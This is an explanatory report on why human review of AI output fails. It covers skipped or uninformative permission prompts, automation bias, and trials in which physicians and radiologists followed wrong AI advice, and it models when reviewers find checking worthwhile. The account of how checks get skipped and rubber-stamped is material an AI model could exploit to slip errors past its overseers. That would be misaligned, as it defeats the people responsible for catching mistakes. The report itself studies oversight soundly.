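# Human review of AI output: why checks that are thorough get skipped and checks that are easy catch little

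## What a human check is for and the two ways it fails

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and produces text, computer code or instructions in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM writes fluently whether or not its answer is right. It may misstate a date, write code with a security hole or cite a book that does not exist. Researchers call such invented material a hallucination. Companies that offer chatbots therefore warn users that the system makes mistakes and recommend that they check important information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this practice.

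Checking became harder when LLMs began to act as well as write. An agent is an LLM that acts by itself, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to this definition that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces intermediate steps faster than a person can read them. The person who wants the job done is usually also the one who must supervise the agent.

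A review step is any point at which a system or an employer asks a person to check an AI output or action before it takes effect. Three kinds are common:

- **Checking a written answer.** Someone reads what the LLM has produced and decides whether to use it. Usually no software enforces this, so the check happens only if the reader bothers.
- **Approving a plan.** Before starting work, an agent lists what it intends to do and waits for the user to accept, change or reject the list.
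- **Answering a permission prompt.** A message asks the user to allow or refuse one action, such as deleting a folder.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve individual operations. One request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of these permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Users may reject a plan that has no errors because they have thought of something better. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped showing most permission prompts by default to individual subscribers and teams, and handed the decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each action.

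### Meaningful and moderate

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what it does. Such review is meaningful if it improves results by catching real errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise distinguishes oversight that improves decisions from oversight that is a procedural formality.

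Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight reduces risk only if the person doing it has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job. That control includes the ability to keep paying attention. If supervising a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the arrangement fails this condition, even if the person means well and the stop button works.

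So a check must also demand little enough that people carry it out every time. Its verification burden is the time, attention and knowledge a person needs to find out whether an output is right. The need for knowledge is easy to overlook, but in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of LLM users, missing expertise seemed to explain most of the cases in which participants did not verify an answer.

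People tend to skip, skim or switch off demanding checks, while the easy checks they do perform tend to catch little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and found both failures. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine and takes a second to approve, but approval authorises whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't give the user enough information to judge it.

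The two counts add up to more than 105, so at least six reports involved both problems. This fits the study's conclusion that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. But reports of trouble do not show how often prompts prevented it, or how often prompts fail in general.

Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between the burden a safeguard puts on the user and the strength of its security guarantee, and they find no existing type that combines a low burden with a strong guarantee. They rate the types by judgement, not measurement, and they rate permission prompts generously. They credit prompts with a strong guarantee because every sensitive action waits for the user's consent. But they also describe users turning into "OK-button machines", and consent guarantees very little when the user has stopped reading the prompts.

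### Four outcomes of a single check

These design failures concern a check that people face many times. On any single output, a reviewer can err by accepting something wrong or rejecting something right. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented numbers for a reviewer who sees 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right (180)** | Correct acceptance: 171 | False rejection: 9 |
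| **Output is wrong (20)** | Missed error: 15 | Catch: 5 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the reviewer stops, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer stops or overturns, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is under-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A person who distrusts a tool may still accept its mistakes because a deadline is near.

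A single accuracy score would hide most of this. The reviewer in the table made the right decision on 176 of 200 outputs, or 88%, while someone who accepted everything unread would score 90% and catch nothing. A rejection rate alone is no better, because it mixes catches with false rejections. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, but nobody can tell how many of those rejections were catches without knowing which actions were harmful. So to measure a catch rate, Anthropic showed a dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

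Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports an error given the same evidence. Suppose an employer, worried by the 15 missed errors in the table, tells the reviewer to be more suspicious. The standard version of the theory assumes that the apparent evidence of error follows two normal curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong. On that assumption, a reviewer who now rejects 20% of right outputs, with unchanged sensitivity, would catch about 55% of wrong ones. Catches would rise from 5 to 11, and false rejections from 9 to 36.

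Reviewers need higher sensitivity to catch more errors without stopping more good work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists obstacles to this, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training.

A check that people skip and a check that tells them nothing both fill the same cell of the table, the missed errors. If the chance that someone performs the check does not depend on whether the output is wrong, then

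overall catch rate = share of outputs checked × catch rate among those checked.

If a thorough check finds 90% of errors but people do it only one time in ten, it stops 9% of errors. A glance that finds only 10% of errors stops more, 10%, if people do it every time. Reviewers may do better than this arithmetic predicts if they check the outputs that look suspicious, and worse if the dangerous errors look ordinary.

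### Three routes to the same missed error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, found that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Effort saving, often called laziness, means skipping or shortening a check because it doesn't seem worth the effort. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering what would follow if it were wrong, and some said they deliberately left simple facts unchecked.

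Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that an LLM had made up. LexBlog (2026), a network of legal blogs, argues that the human reviewer was the safeguard that failed in *Mata v. Avianca*, the leading court case on AI hallucinations, though people usually tell it as a story about an AI inventing cases.

The reason a reviewer fails is harder to identify. Automation bias, for example, could lead a lawyer to miss one false citation among the thirty in an AI-drafted brief. The false citation has a plausible case name, court, volume and page number, so the lawyer takes these details as proof that the case exists and never thinks to check a legal database.

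A lawyer can also become complacent after using the same tool for a year. At first the lawyer looked up every citation, and all of them were real. As other work took up more time, the lawyer checked fewer citations, and eventually none. By contrast, a lawyer who skips the check to save effort knows that LLMs invent cases, but decides that the risk is too small to justify spending the whole evening on thirty look-ups, and files the brief.

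The court receives the same document whether the lawyer trusted the output because it looked polished or skipped the check to save effort. A warning that LLMs invent cases might prompt the first lawyer to check, but the second already knows that they do. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as typically unintentional, which doesn't fit the second lawyer well, although this lawyer has also accepted a wrong output.

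In practice, fatigue and growing trust can both reduce checking and are hard to tell apart. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a study of people planning work together with LLMs, rated their prior trust in LLMs in general at 3.6 on a seven-point scale and their trust in the system after using it at 5.5. Later in their sessions they also checked less, accepting plausible results without reviewing everything those results depended on. The study attributes this to fatigue, but growing trust would produce the same behaviour. Agents' permission records are ambiguous in the same way. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not from growing trust.

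### The irony of automation

The worry about human monitors is much older than LLMs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial process control, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Manual skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault deteriorate without use, yet a breakdown calls for more skill than normal operation does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

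Bainbridge had already noticed both ways a check can fail. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A common remedy was to make operators keep a written log of the readings. Operators did this easy check faithfully, but it caught little because, as Bainbridge observed, people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

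Researchers in aviation and other fields studied these problems in later decades, and they produced much of the vocabulary of complacency and automation bias. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the expectation that a "human in the loop" will prevent unintended harm comes from aviation. They extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that long use weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, though they describe the evidence for agents as still emerging.

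Some of the 1983 paper doesn't apply to LLMs. Its half-hour limit is for watching a display where almost nothing changes. That describes someone watching an agent work without incident all afternoon better than someone reading a draft brief, who has plenty to look at. Bainbridge also called the monitor's task impossible when a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more factors. Whether this is true of LLM output depends on the item being checked. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but judging a long argument in an unfamiliar area of law may take as much knowledge as writing it.

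## Finding out whether reviewers notice wrong answers

People who ask an LLM a question usually read its answer before working out their own. This order matters because of anchoring, the tendency of a starting value or idea to pull later judgements towards it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25% and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts. Many later experiments have found the same effect, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ranks it among the most robust findings about human decisions.

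An LLM's answer is a far more reasonable starting point than the spin of a wheel, since it concerns the question and is often right. It also comes with reasons. A reviewer who starts from it may look for signs that it is right and stop after finding a few, without asking what else could be true. The easiest signs to find are confident wording, technical detail and references, and a wrong answer can have all of these.

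Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, asked 162 participants who reported medical training or clinical experience to describe what had changed their minds. Each participant answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight LLMs and could then revise the answer. One participant answered a question about cervical cancer correctly, then changed the answer after fixing on a phrase in the analysis about "the disruption of normal cell cycle regulation". Another rightly gave little weight to a patient's earwax because the patient heard well, but switched answers when the LLM raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. The most common pattern in the written explanations that the researchers coded, at 58.9%, was deference to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

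Participants wrote these explanations after learning the correct answers, so hindsight may have influenced them. Across the eight models, participants also switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of only 2.81% of trials, and their overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests why fluent text might be especially hard to check. Software that marks a suspicious region on a scan shows the doctor where to look, and looking takes seconds. An LLM's diagnosis is a finished conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. The review also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their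 accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so part of what people call automation bias may be the way people respond to advice in general.

People who read the AI's answer first can do as well as people who form their own view beforehand. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 physicians. On difficult cases, those who used the AI from the start scored 85% and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better.

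But the AI scored close to 90% by itself in that trial, so physicians who anchored on its answers were mostly anchoring on good ones. We can't learn much from the result about what happens when an answer is wrong. To learn more, researchers have to examine the wrong answers separately. They can either plant errors or wait for the system to make its own.

### Planting errors in the advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which they planted errors in LLM output. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. This makes the trial a demanding test, because the reviewers knew that LLMs make mistakes and had practised looking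 for them.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The 22 physicians in the control group could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the AI was optional, and everyone could also use conventional resources. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

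The control group scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians named the correct diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the six cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the other three would have been about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger still, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT.

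The trial cannot show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The trial does establish that physicians who knew about LLM errors let enough of them through to lower their scores substantially. But because it scored physicians on a marking scheme, it does not show what share of the planted errors they caught.

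### When the answer comes with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the AI's real answers, including its mistakes, and recorded each physician's answer before and after the physician saw the AI's advice. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, passes them to an LLM and returns an answer with the passages it used. The experiment used Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that a clinic could run on its own computers.

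Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer unaided. The screen then showed CORA's answer and the cited passages, and the physician had to mark each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer before keeping or changing the original choice. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that CORA was wrong on some questions, and they asked participants not to consult textbooks, colleagues or other resources.

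The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

Those totals mix decisions in which CORA could have helped with decisions in which it could have done harm. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures, each restricted to cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

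adoption of correct advice = decisions in which the physician switched to CORA's answer ÷ decisions in which the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

resistance to wrong advice = decisions in which the physician kept the original answer ÷ decisions in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

A physician with perfect judgement would score 100% on both adoption and resistance. One who copied CORA every time would score 100% on adoption and zero on resistance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The actual physicians were well away from both extremes. They followed good advice more often than bad, so their reliance was selective rather than the blanket deference that "automation bias" suggests. They still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

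Whether they gave it up depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice when initially wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice when initially right | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but almost never when the citations looked unconvincing. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it covers the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that would settle the question. For example, a guideline might list a drug among the treatments for a condition without saying that it is the best choice for the patient described.

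Physicians had good reason to use citations as a guide. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the errors among the supported answers were the hardest to notice, because they passed the test that physicians were using to find errors.

The 34.8% is based on only 23 decisions, so a single physician's choice moves it by more than four points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, and the interval for the 92.0% runs from 79.2% to 100%. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

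Its cause is uncertain too. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported CORA's answer, and they did so after seeing that answer. Someone already persuaded by the answer might have read the cited passage generously, so the "supports" rating could have resulted from being persuaded rather than caused it. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even randomly selected citations raised people's stated trust in LLM answers. That is better evidence that citations themselves increase trust, though the study's participants were not experts and it measured trust instead of decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with citations that actually support them, only match their topic or contradict them.

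In some ways the study gave reviewers an unusually good chance of noticing errors. They committed to their own answer first, which is a remedy that designers propose for over-reliance. They had to assess every citation, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. But they could not look anything up, whereas a dermatologist at work could open the full guideline. The 64.6% therefore measures how well physicians noticed errors using only what was on the screen.

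### How the average can rise while errors get through

The published counts also show how physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physician right after seeing CORA | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) | 608 (82.6%) |

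Good advice raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Wrong advice lowered it by more than 18, but physicians met good advice seven times as often. The overall change is the average of the two effects, weighted by how often each kind of advice occurred:

0.875 × 16.1 − 0.125 × 18.5 = about 11.8 percentage points.

You can therefore infer very little about the catch rate from a high average. If physicians reacted to right and wrong advice exactly as they did here, using CORA would raise their average score as long as it was wrong on fewer than nearly 47% of questions. With a better model that was wrong on only 2%, the gain would rise to about 15 points, but physicians would still correctly answer only a third of the questions that the model got wrong. In reality, people would probably be warier of a system that failed half the time, while complacency would make the better model's rare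 errors harder to catch.

The 33.7% is not quite a catch rate as defined earlier, because a physician could reject CORA's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one. Unlike the 64.6%, it includes the 44 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice in which the physician's own first answer was also wrong. The physician did not end up with the right answer in any of those 44. Reviewers may miss an error either because the AI persuaded them to give up a correct answer or because they never had one.

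Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could separate the two in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI produced running suggestions in every consultation, and software randomly assigned whether the physician could see them. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations when the suggestions were visible, compared with 62.3% when they were hidden.

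In 51 of the consultations where physicians could see the AI's suggestions, its leading suggestion was wrong, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). Not all of these matches can be attributed to deference, because some cases misled physicians even without the AI's help. Physicians who could not see the AI's wrong suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 points, with a confidence interval from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of 37. The study was too small to settle whether physicians over-relied on the system. The system's manufacturer is listed among the authors' affiliations.

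In an exploratory analysis from that study, AI help raised accuracy by about 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 on the easiest. Physicians get most easy cases right on their own, so their accuracy has more room to fall.

People also abandon some right answers for reasons other than wrong advice. Of the 23 answers that Chanda and colleagues' physicians overturned, the counts imply that six were in decisions where CORA agreed with the physician and both were right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of clinicians diagnosing ear photographs with help from an image-recognition system, reports the same pattern on a larger scale. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, clinicians corrected 384 errors but changed 46 right answers to wrong ones, and in 33 of those 46 their first diagnosis had matched the AI's. Asking people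 to reconsider can unsettle them even when the advice agrees with them. A count of overturned answers therefore overstates the harm done by wrong advice unless researchers also record what the advice was.

### What experience protects against

Before LLMs were common, radiologists provided some of the clearest evidence that experts follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. For each mammogram, a supposed AI system suggested a category that the researchers had actually chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

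| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were good, and the more experienced radiologists did better only when the suggestion was wrong. An employer who watched them work with a reliable system could therefore conclude that the junior radiologists needed no more supervision than the senior ones. Even the very experienced group, who had more than 15 years' experience on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), misread most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

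The 45.5% is a rough figure because the top group had only five people. The experiment also had an artificially high error rate and no consequences for patients, and it compared good advice with bad advice instead of with no advice. It shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the same question with a real AI product and a comparison without AI. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these images slightly less often.

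In these cases the AI marked nothing, and the readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. When it wrongly marked healthy images as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% of them, compared with 21% when they read alone. If they had simply deferred to the AI, they would have cleared fewer than they did alone.

The distinction between false statements and omissions also matters for text. A reviewer can confirm every statement in an LLM's treatment plan and never notice that it lacks an urgent test. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested LLMs and medical AI tools on real requests from general physicians to specialists, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. Checking only what the plan says would catch few of those. The reviewer also needs an independent idea of what the plan should contain,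 which comes with experience.

Experience can also make people reject good advice. In the ear-disease study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases. Part of their resistance may have come from response bias, a general reluctance to change their minds, rather than a better ability to spot errors.

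### When reviewers reject good advice

Rejecting good advice also lowers accuracy and can cancel the benefit of an accurate system. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had prompted it badly, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas, but they did not test these explanations.

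The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had the same problem in a milder form. They scored 82.6% with CORA's help, but would have scored 87.5% by copying all of its answers. They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers and gave wrong answers in 67 decisions where it was right. This left them with a lower score because every mistake on an exam counts the same. In a clinic, their review could still be worthwhile if the 31 errors they corrected were dangerous and most of the 67 they introduced were minor.

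Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges with the model per case and often left out valuable recommendations it had made. Had they included those recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' plans and the AI's, so the physicians were contributing something the model lacked.

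## Working out whether people will make the effort

The physicians in these experiments had agreed to look at the AI's answers, and researchers recorded what they did. At work, a reviewer first has to decide whether to look at all. That decision is easier to predict if we consider how much time and effort the check takes than if we put it down to laziness.

### When a check pays for itself

A check pays for the reviewer when

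p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss the reviewer would suffer from a missed error, and c is the cost of checking. L can include embarrassment or a reprimand as well as rework, but it is simplest to count both L and c in minutes.

Suppose an LLM gets 2% of its outputs wrong, a two-minute check finds 70% of the errors, and each missed error wastes an hour of the reviewer's time. A check then saves the reviewer an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.84 minutes. That is less than the two minutes it takes, so the reviewer skips it. But the same error might waste 600 minutes across the organisation, because colleagues build on it before anyone notices. The check then saves the organisation an average of 8.4 minutes, so the reviewer should make it.

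| Error rate | Return to the reviewer (L = 60) | Return to the organisation (L = 600) | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 minutes | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 2% | 0.84 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.5% | 0.21 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 2 minutes |

Checking breaks even for the reviewer at an error rate of about 4.8%, and for the organisation at about 0.48%. Between those rates, the reviewer gains by skipping a check that the organisation needs. A better model makes this worse at first. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the reviewer has even less reason to check, but the check is still just worthwhile for the organisation.

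Volume is also a problem, because checking 200 outputs a day at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. With a 2% error rate, four of the 200 are wrong, and the checks catch 2.8 of them on average. That saves the organisation 1,680 minutes. It saves the reviewer only 168 minutes, while the checks take 400. Even a conscientious reviewer who has other duties will have to skip some checks.

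A two-minute check is also harder to justify when other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who faces a queue of AI drafts. In the model, when risky drafts become more common, congestion makes the reviewer's attention scarcer. The reviewer then lets more medium-risk drafts through unread and spends less effort on the others than on equally risky drafts before.

Reviewers can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. With those numbers, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who minimises the total time lost checks for longer when the drafts are worse: about 4 minutes at an error rate of 2% and 12 minutes at 10%. In both cases the worker stops when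 further checking would take more time than it saves, so about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better model therefore saves this worker time, but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the model's own error rate falls below about 0.85%.

Lijo's worker counts the whole 600-minute loss. If the worker personally loses only 60 minutes, the threshold from the same formula rises to 10%, so at an error rate of 2% the worker checks nothing.

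### What people say about checking, and what moves them

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 187 LLM users online, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant considered both the impact of a mistake and how illogical the answer seemed, which is close to weighing L and p in the formula above.

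These figures probably overstate how much people check. Some participants who said they always verified also admitted relying uncritically on LLM summaries. The study also cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on LLM output without verifying it, and one by EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. The surveys had different respondents and questions, and all relied on self-reports.

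Some users avoid the effort of checking by doing the task another way. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university between May and September 2025. Thirty-one described checking LLM output against other sources, and 22 had stopped using LLMs for particular tasks because of the trouble involved. One gave up asking for research papers after repeatedly getting fake ones and concluding that sifting through them would take at least as long as finding real papers. Only one student avoided LLMs entirely. These students had a strong reason to care about errors, since a false citation in their own work would hurt them.

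Interviews can't show whether the effort of checking causes people to check less. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 people across five studies. Earlier experiments had generally found that explanations did not stop people accepting wrong AI answers, and the team suspected that checking those explanations had been about as much work as doing the task. In the new studies, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit.

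Their results mostly fit this idea. In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference to over-reliance, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, because following a highlighted line is far easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

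The researchers also varied the reward for a correct answer. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when it was 50 cents than when it was one cent. So people responded both to how much effort checking took and to how much money was at stake.

Checking was unusually reliable with the mazes, though, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly went through a wall. An LLM's explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. The citations that persuaded dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study to give up correct answers had none. An explanation that is quick to read lowers c, but it helps only if d stays high.

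### Less effort with a better AI

If reviewers weigh effort in this way, they should work less when they know the AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each spent an hour reviewing 44 job applications to decide which applicants had enough mathematical ability for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision as right or wrong. Recruiters received their usual hourly pay plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

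Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with a system how often it was right. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The table gives estimates for those 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters and excluding 19 people who failed an attention check.

| AI system | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
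|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 seconds | – | 72.3% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 30.2 seconds | 53% | 75.4% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 18.8 seconds | 74% | 74.4% |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 18.8 seconds | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those with no AI, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they clicked to reveal more of an application. So the weaker system made recruiters work harder, but there is no clear evidence that the stronger one made them work less than they would have without AI.

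Dell'Acqua's better-known conclusion, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions, has weaker support. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer, though still borderline, on a ten-point scale that also factored in the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a stronger claim from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI, but the table shows that they did slightly better.

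Collins asks whether the partnership works better when the human isn't paying attention. In this experiment it would have, since recruiters who copied the 85% system every time would have been correct about ten percentage points more often than they were. Those with the near-perfect system knew that it was almost never wrong, yet they overruled it in about 15% of cases and spent nearly as long on each application as people working alone. Someone who only wanted to save effort would have accepted every recommendation in seconds. So the wish to save effort explains part of what reviewers do, and confidence in their own judgement probably explains some of the rest.

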